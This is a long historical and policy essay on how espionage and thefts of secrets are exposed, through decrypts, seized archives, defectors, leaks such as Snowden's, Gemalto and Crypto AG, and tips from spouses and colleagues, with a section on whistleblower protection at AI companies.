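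Moscow could also rescue its spies if it learned in time which ones were being identified. Philby followed the search for HOMER, and in May 1951 Maclean fled to the Soviet Union with Guy Burgess, another British diplomat and Soviet agent, before MI5 questioned him. An arrest depends on keeping the suspect unaware of the decrypts, even though the decrypts themselves are safe.

Weisband escaped an espionage charge for much the same reason as Hall, since a trial would have meant discussing in public what he had betrayed. Jones York, an aircraft engineer whom Venona had helped to expose, told the FBI in 1950 that Weisband had once been his Soviet handler. Weisband refused to appear before a grand jury and spent a year in prison for contempt of court.

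### Three conditions

Stored messages can reveal a theft only if someone sent them, someone else kept copies, and the cipher later failed. The Venona codebreakers lost a large part of the evidence at each of these stages. The KGB also communicated in person and by courier, which left no telegrams. The codebreakers had only a fraction of the telegrams that the Soviet services did send. The New York offices of the KGB and Soviet military intelligence sent an estimated 1,300 messages in 1940, which remain unread because the cipher held.

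Decryption can also take many years. The KGB used an older codebook in 1942 and 1943, which American analysts did not break until 1953. They had held a partial copy for eight years, but could not tell what it was for until they had broken the code without it. Soviet officers had tried to burn the codebook in June 1941, when their consulate in Petsamo, Finland, was overrun. The Germans kept the remains, and an American team found a photocopy in a castle in Saxony in 1945.

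The programme kept translating messages until 1980 because the FBI, the CIA and their allies were still following leads. It closed when the cases had become too old to investigate.

### The encryption warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA (2026) advised the operators of America's most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist future quantum computers. Its new reason was that AI companies had told the government of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agency called these discoveries, combined with the older worry about quantum computers, "a significant threat".

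In a separate statement the same day, however, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency assess that the AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, likewise reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption.

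The government has not published the discoveries. A US official quoted in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, declined to name the companies but said the warning was not about the theoretical findings Anthropic had published that week. Those findings, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, included a method that quantum computers could use even against post-quantum encryption, though the threat remains largely hypothetical. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, some widely used to secure websites, which gives some idea of the scope.

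Upgrading encryption software doesn't protect traffic that someone has already collected. When two computers set up an encrypted connection, they usually exchange public values and rely on a hard mathematical problem to agree on a secret key. An eavesdropper who records the connection has both the public values and the encrypted data. If he can later solve the mathematical problem, he can work out the key and read everything he recorded.

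The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The idea predates the AI discoveries. The NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023) warned that attackers could take data now and decrypt it later with a quantum computer. AI may have changed the timetable, since a mathematical shortcut that runs on ordinary computers would not have to wait for a quantum one. Nobody outside the government and the companies can say whether the undisclosed discoveries include such a shortcut.

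Such a break would help both thieves and the people looking for them. Someone who intercepted an encrypted file of trade secrets or model weights in 2024 could decrypt it years later, with no new break-in for the owner to notice. But intelligence agencies, including American ones, also hold large stores of other countries' traffic. If an agency has recorded an organisation discussing a theft it benefited from, over a connection that used one of the weakened methods, the theft could come to light the way Fuchs's did.

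How much old traffic could be decrypted depends on details that are still secret. Venona's codebreakers could read only messages encrypted with one-time pad pages that the Soviets had reused. A modern attack might have to recover a separate key for every connection, and if each key took weeks of computing, an agency would decrypt only the recordings it already had reason to suspect. Messages encrypted with a one-time pad that was never reused would stay unreadable whatever the AI companies have found.

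## Seized documents and opened archives

Encryption protects a message only in transit. When a telegram about a Soviet spy reached Moscow, staff decrypted it and filed the plain text with the spy's earlier reports, records of his payments and his handlers' opinions of him. Venona's codebreakers never read most of the telegrams they collected, but anyone with access to the right archive could have read them without breaking a cipher.

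Intelligence services keep such files because handlers change posts and their successors need to know who the spies are. The ministries and factories that ask for stolen documents also want to know whether the documents have arrived. The secrets' owner can learn of the theft from these files only if the receiving organisation loses control of them. This has happened when police seized a suspect's papers, when a government surrendered its own, when a state collapsed, and when an archivist copied files he handled.

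### Khan's centrifuges and the Libyan papers

In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job at an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. These machines spin uranium gas very fast to separate the isotope needed for reactor fuel and bombs. In the autumn of 1974 Khan spent 16 days at Urenco's plant in Almelo, helping to translate German documents on its newest centrifuge. At about the same time he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister and offered to help build a bomb. He left for Pakistan in December 1975, did not return, and soon took charge of the country's uranium enrichment.

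The Dutch suspected Khan early. A colleague, Frits Veerman, had seen classified drawings in Khan's home and warned his superiors, and in October 1975 Khan's employer moved him away from centrifuge work. The public heard about the case in 1979 from West German television. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of trying to obtain classified information by letter, but an appeal court overturned the verdict two years later because he had not properly received the summons.

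It took much longer to find out where the designs had gone next. In October 2003 a search of a German-owned ship turned up centrifuge parts bound for Libya. That December, after months of secret talks with the United States and Britain, Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. It opened its sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. According to the Los Angeles Times (2004), the programme was older and more advanced than outside intelligence agencies had imagined. Libya said that much of its technology, including designs for a warhead, had come from a network headed by Khan. The IAEA reported that Libya had received documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. Inspectors had also been finding Urenco-type centrifuges in Iran.

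The warhead designs seem to have come from China. MEED's *China to probe nuclear claims* cites a US newspaper for this, and Western officials have long believed that China gave Pakistan such a design in the early 1980s. If so, China shared the secret with an ally, and Khan's network copied and sold it.

The papers a government surrenders can be incomplete even when it is trying to cooperate. Libya at first dated its contacts with Khan to 1995. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* explains that this was only the year Libya agreed the deals that brought it centrifuge technology. By 2008 the inspectors had concluded that Khan's network had operated for a decade longer than previously known, according to The Independent. They also traced the source of another set of Libyan documents, on microfiche. These were German plans from the mid-1980s for handling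 and reprocessing nuclear fuel, and they referred to the engineering companies that had done the work. Staff at the companies told the inspectors that the designers had known only that the job was secret and that the plant would stand in a "hot and dry climate".

Libya's files could show what Libya had bought, but not who else had copies of the same material. Gulf News' *Report on Libya details robust nuclear trade* notes that much of the Khan network's sensitive information was in electronic form, and that the network had other customers whose identities remain unknown. Officials found blueprints for at least two types of nuclear weapon on computers belonging to Swiss businessmen who had worked with Khan. The Swiss government considered many of the seized files too dangerous to keep and had them destroyed while prosecutors were still building a case against the businessmen.

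### The East German files

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, ran its foreign espionage through a branch called the HVA. After the communist government fell in the winter of 1989–90, activists occupied the Stasi's offices, but the transitional authorities allowed the HVA to dissolve itself. Its officers spent the first half of 1990 shredding and erasing most of its files.

Two important records survived. One was SIRA, an electronic register of the material spies had delivered, which archivists managed to read in 1998. The other was a set of microfilmed index cards, known in Germany as Rosenholz, that the CIA acquired soon after the collapse in circumstances it has never fully explained. The CIA let German investigators take notes from the films in 1993 and returned copies on disc between 2000 and 2003.

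The HVA kept its spies' names separate from the records of their work, so identifying a spy meant combining the two. Each delivery in SIRA has a registration number and a cover name. For example, a source called FROEBEL, number XV/6603/80, delivered 5,344 items between 1982 and 1989. One set of Rosenholz cards links the numbers to cover names, and another links them to real names and dates of birth. An investigator with access to both SIRA and Rosenholz can trace a stolen document to a person. But the HVA often registered several people under one number, including relatives and people it only hoped to recruit, so a card alone does not prove that someone was a spy.

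Rainer Rupp's case shows how much depended on the name cards. Rupp, an economist, had been passing NATO documents to East Germany since 1977. In 1990 a former HVA analyst told West German investigators that a source at NATO headquarters had the cover name Topaz, but he did not know the source's real name. The investigators identified Rupp only in 1993, with the help of the CIA's films, and a court sentenced him to 12 years in prison the following year.

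Few spies received sentences like that. German prosecutors drew on files and former officers' testimony to open roughly 3,000 inquiries into West Germans suspected of spying for the East, and courts convicted about 250 people. Ordinary espionage had to be prosecuted within five years, so by the time the discs arrived, prosecutors could bring only the more serious charge of treason. In 1995 Germany's constitutional court also ruled out most prosecutions of East Germans who had directed the spying from their own country.

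SIRA is also unusual because it records industrial espionage in enough detail for economists to study its effects. In the working paper *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) count 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. Half the informants delivered four items or fewer. The HVA's clerks logged all of these small thefts, which a victim would have had little chance of noticing.

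The clerks worked from requests. In November 1986, for example, the head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena applied for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. His application received a number, and during 1988 sources called "Zelter" and "Joker" delivered material that partly fulfilled it.

The economists wanted to know whether the stolen information helped East German industry catch up with West Germany's. They sorted the information into 16 industries, using the keywords that the clerks had attached to each item. For each industry they calculated total factor productivity, which is roughly how much it produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They then tested whether the productivity gap between East and West Germany narrowed more after a larger inflow of stolen information. They allowed for the initial gap and for each side's own research, which they approximated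 with patent applications.

This comparison could mislead if the Stasi concentrated on industries the government already favoured, since these might have caught up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore ran one test using only informants who were already active at the start of the period and another using informants who suddenly stopped reporting. Both gave somewhat larger effects than the main estimate. They also found no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, which did not receive the Stasi's information.

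In the published version, in the *American Economic Review*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) conclude that without industrial espionage the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, a ratio of 40 per cent would have been about 35 per cent without espionage. Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality items, and industries already close to the West German level benefited most.

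The study makes a good case that the thefts helped, but the exact figure is less certain. Keywords describe an item's subject rather than its value, and nobody knows why some informants stopped reporting. FROEBEL, the most productive source, worked at the East German embassy in Washington, so some of his thousands of items may have been publicly available. The working paper also found that espionage tended to crowd out East Germany's own research.

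### Mitrokhin's notes and Melita Norwood

Vasili Mitrokhin worked in the KGB's foreign intelligence archive and spent years secretly copying and summarising the files he handled. On 24 March 1992, after the Americans had turned him down, he walked into a British embassy in a Baltic capital. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *The Mitrokhin Inquiry Report* (2000) recounts that he returned two weeks later with more than 2,000 typed pages. British intelligence brought him and his family to Britain that autumn. His material led to over 3,500 reports for 36 countries.

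The notes contained no KGB documents or copies of them. Jack Straw, the Home Secretary, told Parliament that they therefore had no direct value as evidence, according to Hansard (1999), the official record of debates. They also reflect one man's choices about what to write down. The Churchill Archives Centre's *The Papers of Vasiliy Mitrokhin (1922–2004)*, a guide to the collection in Cambridge, warns that the college cannot establish whether the information is true. But Tony Blair, then Prime Minister, called the material's authenticity "proved beyond doubt" in a statement recorded in Hansard (2000). Investigators, unlike outside historians, could check Mitrokhin's leads against their own files, but there may still be mistakes in cases nobody checked.

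The best-known name in the notes was Melita Norwood. In the 1940s she was secretary to the chairman of a British metals research association that did secret work for the atomic programme. Her KGB codename was HOLA. MI5 had doubts about her as early as 1945, and an investigation that began in 1965 convinced it that she had been a spy. MI5 had no evidence it could use in court, and it decided not to question her because doing so would have revealed what it knew about other cases.

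Mitrokhin's notes confirmed the suspicion in 1992. MI5 again chose not to question Norwood, at first to protect the source and other leads, and then because of her age and the decades that had passed. It did not consult the government's law officers, who are responsible for such decisions, and her case then "slipped out of sight" for about five years. In March 1999 the Attorney General advised that the last chance to prosecute had been in 1992. A court would have considered a trial unfair because the authorities had known about her for so long without acting. A BBC journalist interviewed Norwood, then 87, that August, and *The Times* named her on 11 September.

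MI5 told the Intelligence and Security Committee that Norwood's contribution was probably marginal, although newspapers had presented her as an important atomic spy. Her employer had studied metal casings for the uranium fuel in British reactors, while the Soviets copied an American design. MI5 thought her information saved the Soviets a few weeks at most. It had some reason to play down a spy it had failed to prosecute, but the technical argument is plausible.

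The archive also supported the confession of John Symonds, a former police officer who claimed in the mid-1980s that he had worked for the KGB. The authorities had not taken his confession seriously. Mitrokhin's notes listed him as an agent called SCOT, though they indicated that the KGB did not trust him. Prosecutors had already granted him immunity in an inquiry into police corruption.

Notes like Mitrokhin's can still lead to a conviction if investigators find other evidence in time. His notes reportedly helped the FBI find Robert Lipka, a former NSA clerk who had sold documents to the KGB in the 1960s. An FBI agent posing as a Russian officer got Lipka to discuss his past spying, and Lipka pleaded guilty in 1997.

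### Koval, Seborer and the name behind "Godsend"

The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, exposed its own agent George Koval. He was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his family in 1932, and returned to the United States as a GRU agent in 1940. The US Army drafted him and sent him to atomic plants at Oak Ridge and Dayton, where his work on radiation safety gave him wide access. He left for Moscow in 1948 and died there in 2006. Most Americans first heard of him in November 2007, when President Putin posthumously made him a Hero of the Russian Federation. The FBI had been investigating him since the 1950s but had kept the case quiet.

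Researchers needed two archives to identify Oscar Seborer. In the 1990s Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, received permission to read old KGB files for a book project, and he filled notebooks with extracts that became public in 2009. A 1947 message in the notebooks describes a source called "Godsend", who had been at Los Alamos and supplied information about the atomic bomb, but Vassiliev had not seen the source's real name.

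The name was in the files of the FBI. In 1954 and 1955 Isidore Needleman, a lawyer who had worked for the Soviet trading company Amtorg, asked an American communist called Jack Childs to help him get news of some friends in Moscow. Needleman did not know that Childs reported to the FBI. In November 1955 he wrote on a piece of paper that Oscar Seborer had given the Soviets "the formula for the 'A' bomb", and then burned it. The FBI released the relevant pages in 2011 among tens of thousands of others. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, matched them to Vassiliev's notes:

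| KGB message of 1947 | American records |
|---|---|
| "Godsend" had been at Los Alamos | Seborer served there as an Army technician from 1944 to 1946 |
| He was thought to be at university | Seborer began a master's course at Michigan in September 1947 |
| Moscow wanted him to return to Los Alamos | Seborer applied for a civilian job there in May 1947, then withdrew |
| Two other members of his group were his brothers | Seborer had brothers called Max and Stuart, among others |
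| "Intermediary", who worked at Amtorg, had organised the group | Needleman worked at Amtorg |

Thousands of veterans of the atomic programme had gone to university by 1947, so most of these details are weak evidence on their own. The combination of Los Alamos, the brothers and Amtorg is much harder to explain by chance, and Needleman's statements came from a separate source.

Nobody knows how much Seborer gave away. According to the same KGB message, his group "had hardly been used for work", which is hard to reconcile with Needleman's boast. Klehr and Haynes suggest that Seborer may have supplied the GRU before the KGB took over the group. They also point to a Soviet medal he received in 1964. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The story of Oscar Seborer* still describes Fuchs as by far the most damaging of the laboratory's wartime spies.

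The FBI could not investigate Seborer thoroughly without casting suspicion on Childs, who, with his brother Morris, was among its most valuable informants. It persuaded a worried relative to write a letter asking what had become of the family, and used the letter as an excuse for a few interviews. Seborer had left the United States in 1951, more than three years before the FBI first heard of his spying, and he died in Moscow in 2015.

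### Xu Yanjun's phone

An intelligence officer arrested today may be carrying some of the records of his work. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, cultivated an engineer at GE Aviation, hoping to obtain the company's methods for making composite fan blades for jet engines. After the FBI and GE found out, the engineer helped agents lure Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him on 1 April 2018.

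Investigators obtained data from Xu's phone, including material he had backed up to Apple's cloud storage. The data included calendar entries, recorded conversations and messages with employees of the French engine maker Safran in the Chinese city of Suzhou. Xu and the employees had discussed infecting a visiting colleague's laptop with malware, and one employee reported in January 2014 that he had planted it. Safran learned of the infection within weeks, but the messages helped establish who was behind it. An American jury convicted Xu in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

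The theft was attributed within four years, which is quick compared with the Cold War cases. But the FBI could seize the phone data only because it already knew about Xu and had persuaded him to leave China. His files then led investigators from one known operation to others.

### Old secrets and late exposure

The dates in the older cases show that an archive often reveals more to the public than to the owner.

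| | First theft | Owner's first strong lead | Name made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan | 1974 or earlier | 1975 | 1979 |
| Rupp | 1977 | 1990 | 1993 |
| Norwood | 1940s or earlier | 1965 | 1999 |
| Koval | about 1944 | 1950s | 2007 |
| Seborer | about 1944 | 1955 | 2019 |

Rupp's case is the only one here in which the seized records identified a spy whom the owner of the secrets did not already suspect by name, and even then a former officer had supplied the cover name. But famous cases are not a fair sample. The thousands of informants recorded in SIRA included many small suppliers whom West German companies had probably never suspected.

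An organisation that received stolen secrets can also choose what it reveals. Russia publicised Koval after his death, when nobody could question him. In the early 1990s, memoirs by KGB officers described a Los Alamos spy called Perseus, and for years some writers looked for him. Klehr and Haynes conclude that Perseus never existed and Russian intelligence invented him to draw attention away from Theodore Hall, whose spying was not yet public.

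## Whistleblowers and leaks from the thief's side

Somebody can also copy a receiving organisation's files while it is still in business and give them to journalists or put them on the internet. The thief, the owner and everyone else then find out at about the same time, whereas a defector tells one government, which can keep quiet for years while it follows up the leads.

A leaker may also expose thefts from victims he has never heard of. In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, gave journalists a huge number of the agency's files. The files covered many separate operations, and reporters spent years working through them. Some companies learned only from those reporters that the NSA or its British counterpart, GCHQ, had been inside their networks.

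### Gemalto and the SIM card keys

Gemalto was the world's largest maker of SIM cards, the chips that identify a phone to its network. Each card holds a secret key, and the phone company has a copy. The Register (2015) describes the keys as 128-bit values, or 16 bytes each, so a file of 300,000 keys would take up less than five megabytes, about the size of one photograph.

When a phone connects, the network sends it a random number. The SIM card and the phone company each combine this number with the secret key to calculate a temporary key, which encrypts the call. An eavesdropper who has stolen the secret key can pick up the random number by radio and do the same calculation. He transmits nothing, so neither the caller nor the phone company can notice him. He can also decrypt calls he recorded before he had the key, because the key on the card never changes.

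On 19 February 2015 The Intercept (2015) published documents from Snowden's files about a joint NSA and GCHQ operation to collect the encryption keys used in SIM cards. GCHQ staff had searched the emails of people at SIM makers and phone companies for files of keys sent between them, which the senders often encrypted weakly or not at all. In one two-week trial in the winter of 2009–10, GCHQ read the email of 130 people and obtained nearly 8,000 keys. In another, it obtained 85,000 from six email addresses. GCHQ had also planted malware on several computers at the SIM maker Gemalto, and its staff wrote on one slide that they "believe we have their entire network".

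Gemalto first heard of the operation when reporters rang for a comment, and its security staff initially found no trace of it. Six days after the story appeared, Gemalto (2015) announced that an operation by the two agencies had "probably happened". Its records showed that in June 2010 someone had tried to spy on the office network at one of its French sites. The next month someone sent a phone company emails from forged Gemalto addresses, with an attachment that could download malware. Gemalto's staff had also noticed attempts to get into the computers of colleagues who dealt with customers. They had responded at the time and reported the emails to the authorities, but could not tell who was responsible. Gemalto did not connect these incidents to a hunt for keys until the intruders' own documents came out four and a half years later.

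Gemalto accepted the intrusions but disputed that they had led to a "massive theft" of its keys. It did not store keys on its office networks, and by 2010 it normally sent them to customers by a secure method. GCHQ's documents recorded that the technique had failed against Pakistani networks, which Gemalto said were using the secure method. Gemalto had never sold SIM cards to four of the twelve phone companies on GCHQ's list, including the Somali one that had lost 300,000 keys. Only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges in one table came from SIM makers.

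These are good reasons to doubt that most of the keys came from Gemalto, but GCHQ had the phone companies' keys regardless of who made the cards.

Gemalto's other assurances were weaker. It reported no breach in the networks that did hold keys, but experts quoted in The Intercept's *Gemalto Doesn’t Know What It Doesn’t Know* (2015) doubted that anyone could establish this in six days. Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) thought the company had merely asked its security team which attacks it had detected, which would not reveal any it had missed. Gemalto also claimed that stolen keys were useless against newer 3G and 4G phones because the thief could not connect to the network. But an eavesdropper doesn't need to connect, and the cryptographer Matthew Green called the claim flatly incorrect. Gemalto's better argument was that some operators add custom algorithms,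 which a thief would also have to obtain.

Gemalto's chief executive, Olivier Piou, decided not to sue the agencies because the company's conclusions would be hard to prove in court. The documents give statistics for only three months of 2010, so the total number of stolen keys is still unknown. What the agencies did with the keys is also unknown.

### Huawei's source code

Snowden's files had already revealed another theft from a technology company. In March 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported on Shotgiant, an NSA operation against the Chinese network equipment maker Huawei. According to the magazine's *Targeting Huawei* (2014), the NSA copied a list of 1,400 customers and the secret source code of individual products, and read much of the staff's email, including the chief executive's. According to one internal document, the agency had "so much data that we don't know what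 to do with it".

The NSA wanted to find out whether Huawei had links to the Chinese military. Sanger and Perlroth report in *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat* that the agency also wanted to exploit Huawei's products to get into the networks of the countries that bought them. Source code would help because it makes flaws easier to find.

Der Spiegel dates the start of the operation to early 2009, while IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Suspicions of China's Huawei Based Partly on NSA's Own Spy Tricks* gives 2007, so the public learned of it five to seven years after it began. The claim about the source code is based on the NSA's own presentation. Huawei's spokesman qualified his response with "If it is true", and the US government declined to discuss specific operations. The claim is probably true, since the NSA had little reason to invent a success in a top-secret briefing, although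 the presentation may exaggerate how much code the agency had.

Lawfare notes that the New York Times withheld technical details of the NSA's operation against Huawei at the Obama administration's request. Huawei therefore learned from the press that the NSA had broken into its network, but not how.

### Crypto AG and the warnings of the 1990s

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. From 1970 it belonged to the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, which hid their ownership behind a Liechtenstein law firm and shares that carried no names. They sold secure machines to a few friendly governments and weakened ones to everyone else. The NSA stole the customers' secrets by intercepting and decrypting their messages.

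The Washington Post's investigation, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, explains how the weakening worked. An electronic cipher machine scrambles a message with a long stream of characters that look random. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, saw that a clever designer could make the stream repeat after a fairly short interval without the customer noticing. A stream that repeats has much the same flaw as the reused one-time pads that exposed Soviet telegrams. The owners wanted weaknesses that the usual statistical tests would miss and that the company could blame on human error if anyone found them.

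Some of the company's own engineers found the weaknesses. Jürg Spörndli and Mengia Caflisch became convinced they could break one model by comparing just 100 characters of encrypted text with the original. Before Caflisch joined the company, another engineer, Peter Frutiger, had apparently repaired Syria's machines without permission. The chief executive dismissed him in 1977, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. The engineers had good evidence that the ciphers were weak, but it did not show who had weakened them or why, and several engineers assumed the German government was imposing limits on the company.

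In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who knew nothing about the rigging, and held him for nine months, until the company paid a million dollars. According to Crypto Museum, the company then dismissed him and asked him to repay the money. Bühler took his suspicions to the Swiss press, and a book about his case appeared in 1994. Frutiger spoke on Swiss television the same year, with his identity concealed. In 1995 the Baltimore Sun reported that NSA officials posing as consultants had met Crypto executives in the 1970s. The officials had given their real names, and an employee had written down the names.

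At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but the company survived. Its chief executive, Michael Grupe, went on television and denied charges he knew to be true. Iran resumed buying almost immediately. In *NSA Backdoors in Crypto AG Ciphering Machines*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) thought that an article on the affair laid out the evidence "pretty well", but still wrote, "We don't know the truth here".

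Swiss officials could have settled the question much earlier. Federal police investigated in 1994 and 1995 but gave up without establishing who owned the company. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993 that foreign intelligence services owned the company, according to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services. The service told neither its minister nor the delegation. Later, with American consent, it used what it knew to read messages from the weakened machines itself.

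The proof came out in February 2020, fifty years after the purchase. The Washington Post and two broadcasters had obtained a 96-page CIA history of the operation, finished in 2004, and a BND oral history compiled in 2008. GPDel found that the CIA had apparently given the Germans a copy of its history in about 2005, and that this version reached the media together with the German papers. The source, who has never come forward, insisted that the journalists publish only excerpts. GPDel has no doubt that the CIA history is authentic, although it contains errors about Switzerland.

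By then the CIA had sold the company's assets, so publication did not end the operation, although more than a dozen countries were still using Crypto machines. The governments whose messages the agencies had read said very little. Swissinfo suggests that any comment would have meant admitting their own negligence. Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, linked to a story from 1995 and remarked, "It's not new news." The rigging had been reported before, but the earlier stories had not established that the CIA owned the company.

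### The i-Soon files

On 16 February 2024 somebody used the code-sharing site GitHub to post more than 500 files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked foreign targets for state agencies. The files included chat logs, contracts, product brochures and lists of victims. One spreadsheet listed 80 overseas targets that the company appeared to have breached and, for many of them, how much data it held. The entries included 95 gigabytes of Indian immigration data and about three terabytes of call records from the South Korean phone company LG U Plus.

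A company on such a list can check its own systems for the stolen data and the date of the theft, which most victims in this history could not do. But i-Soon also used the lists to impress customers, so an entry is a strong lead but not proof. The leak became more credible in March 2025, when American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security with hacking. According to the indictment, i-Soon's price was between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into.

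Nobody has publicly established who posted the files. The chat logs are full of complaints about low pay, which suggests an unhappy employee, but a competitor or a foreign intelligence service could also have done it.

### What makes people leak

Each extra person who knows about a theft could leak it, and the physicist David Robert Grimes has tried to model how the risk grows. But the number of people involved explains little by itself about how Crypto AG kept its secret. The company had more than 250 employees in the 1970s, but the partners told very few of them who owned it. Only one member of the original board knew of the CIA's role. Several European intelligence services also knew, but they had their own reasons to keep quiet, since some were reading the messages or hoped to.

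People who know about a theft also need a reason to expose it, such as a moral objection. Most of the executives who ran the Crypto operation believed in it, and Bobby Ray Inman, a former NSA director, told the Washington Post that he had "zero" qualms. Most of the employees who felt uneasy had not been told the secret. Spörndli stayed for 16 years, telling himself that it might be better if "the good guys in the United States" knew what dictators were up to. Pay or a grudge can also motivate a leak, as may have happened at i-Soon.

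An objector's claims are easy to deny if he has no documents, as Bühler found. The CIA understood this, and in 1982 one of its officers spent several days going through the papers of the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, and sent the incriminating ones to headquarters. Copies of Hagelin's letters with the American codebreaker William Friedman were beyond the officer's reach, because Friedman had left them to an institute in Virginia. Digital files have made proof far easier to carry. A reporter would find GCHQ's own slides and statistics on stolen SIM keys much harder to dismiss than an anonymous contractor's story.

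Leakers risk their jobs and sometimes their freedom. Snowden left for Hong Kong before the first stories appeared. He now lives in Russia and faces charges under the US Espionage Act. American law offers intelligence staff some protection if they take a complaint to an inspector general or to Congress, but none if they give classified files to a newspaper.

### Whistleblower law for AI companies

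California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law to protect whistleblowers specifically at companies that develop the most advanced AI models. It bars these companies from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, but not to the press. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

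The law's special protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a data-centre engineer who happened to see someone copying weights would probably fall outside it. The law also counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. An employee who reported covert copying would have a stronger claim to protection if the copying broke the security rules that large developers must publish and follow.

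Staff at a firm that only hosts a model do not get this protection. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using computing power above a very high threshold, so running another company's model or storing part of its weights does not qualify. Some large cloud companies also train such models, but their staff would be protected only for reports about the company's own conduct as a developer.

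Older laws partly fill the gap. California's general whistleblower statute protects employees of any company in the state who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of state or federal law, and stealing trade secrets is a federal crime. Since 2016, federal law has also shielded people from liability if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime. A host's employee who saw managers secretly combining shares could rely on both laws if the combination was illegal. If it only broke a contract, protection would be much less certain.

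The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect people who report breaches of federal law or security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. As introduced, it covers contractors and former employees, and its definition of an employer does not appear to require that the company trained a model, so it would probably cover hosts. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025.

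## Tips, logs and searches on the owner's side

Owners sometimes discover a theft without the help of a defector or a leak. Spies have families and colleagues who may become suspicious, and most spies do at least part of their copying on the owner's premises or systems, where somebody may notice something odd. *Treason 101*, a US government training text on how spies are caught, attributes about half the arrests of Americans with security clearances to sources inside foreign intelligence services. The other ways it lists are tips from friends or spouses, routine monitoring and the spies' own mistakes.

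The people a spy lives with often see the signs first. He may keep papers in the house, go out at strange hours and spend more than his salary could cover. Some spies also confide in a husband or wife, and the marriage may later end.

### A former wife, a colleague and an anonymous letter

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in late 1967 and offered to sell the key settings for American cipher machines. He photographed key lists that the Navy had authorised him to handle, so none went missing. After he left the Navy in 1976, his friend Jerry Whitworth, who was still serving, supplied him with more. Walker later recruited his brother and son.

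Walker's wife, Barbara, learned of his spying in the late 1960s, when she found incriminating material in his desk, but she did not report him. They divorced in 1976. In November 1984, about 17 years after his first sale of secrets, she told an FBI agent in Massachusetts what she knew. She had been drinking, and the agent filed her account as not worth following up. Early the next year a supervisor came across it and had it sent to Norfolk, Virginia, where Walker lived. The couple's daughter Laura then told agents that her father had tried to recruit her when she was in the Army.

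Agents tapped Walker's telephone, and on 19 May 1985 they followed him to rural Maryland, where he left a bag with 129 classified documents for the Soviets. They arrested him early the next morning. The documents came from the aircraft carrier *Nimitz*, where his son Michael was serving. Barbara Walker had not known that Michael was involved, and later said that she wouldn't have called the FBI if she had.

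Whitworth had nearly exposed the ring himself. In May 1984 he wrote to the FBI in San Francisco under the name "RUS" and offered to reveal a spy ring in return for immunity. The FBI answered through newspaper advertisements, but he lost his nerve. His letters contained no names, so agents had very little to check.

A colleague who reports a suspicion usually has less evidence than a wife does. Ana Montes was a senior analyst of Cuban affairs at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the American military, and had worked for Cuban intelligence since before she joined in 1985. In 1996 a colleague told Scott Carmichael, a DIA security investigator, that he thought she might be under Cuban influence, based mostly on a gut feeling. Montes had passed a lie-detector test two years earlier, and she admitted nothing when Carmichael interviewed her, so he filed his notes and dropped the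 matter.

Montes memorised what she read at work and typed it up on a laptop in her flat. She generally took no documents home, so searching her bag at the door would not have helped.

Four years later Carmichael learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington. The lead reportedly came from intercepted Cuban communications and included details of the agent's travel, including a visit to the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay in July 1996. Carmichael checked DIA travel records, found Montes's name and remembered the interview. Her colleague's suspicion had been of little use until there was a fact to compare with those records. FBI agents secretly searched her flat in May 2001 and found messages to and from the Cubans on her laptop. They arrested her that September, about 16 years after she had joined the agency.

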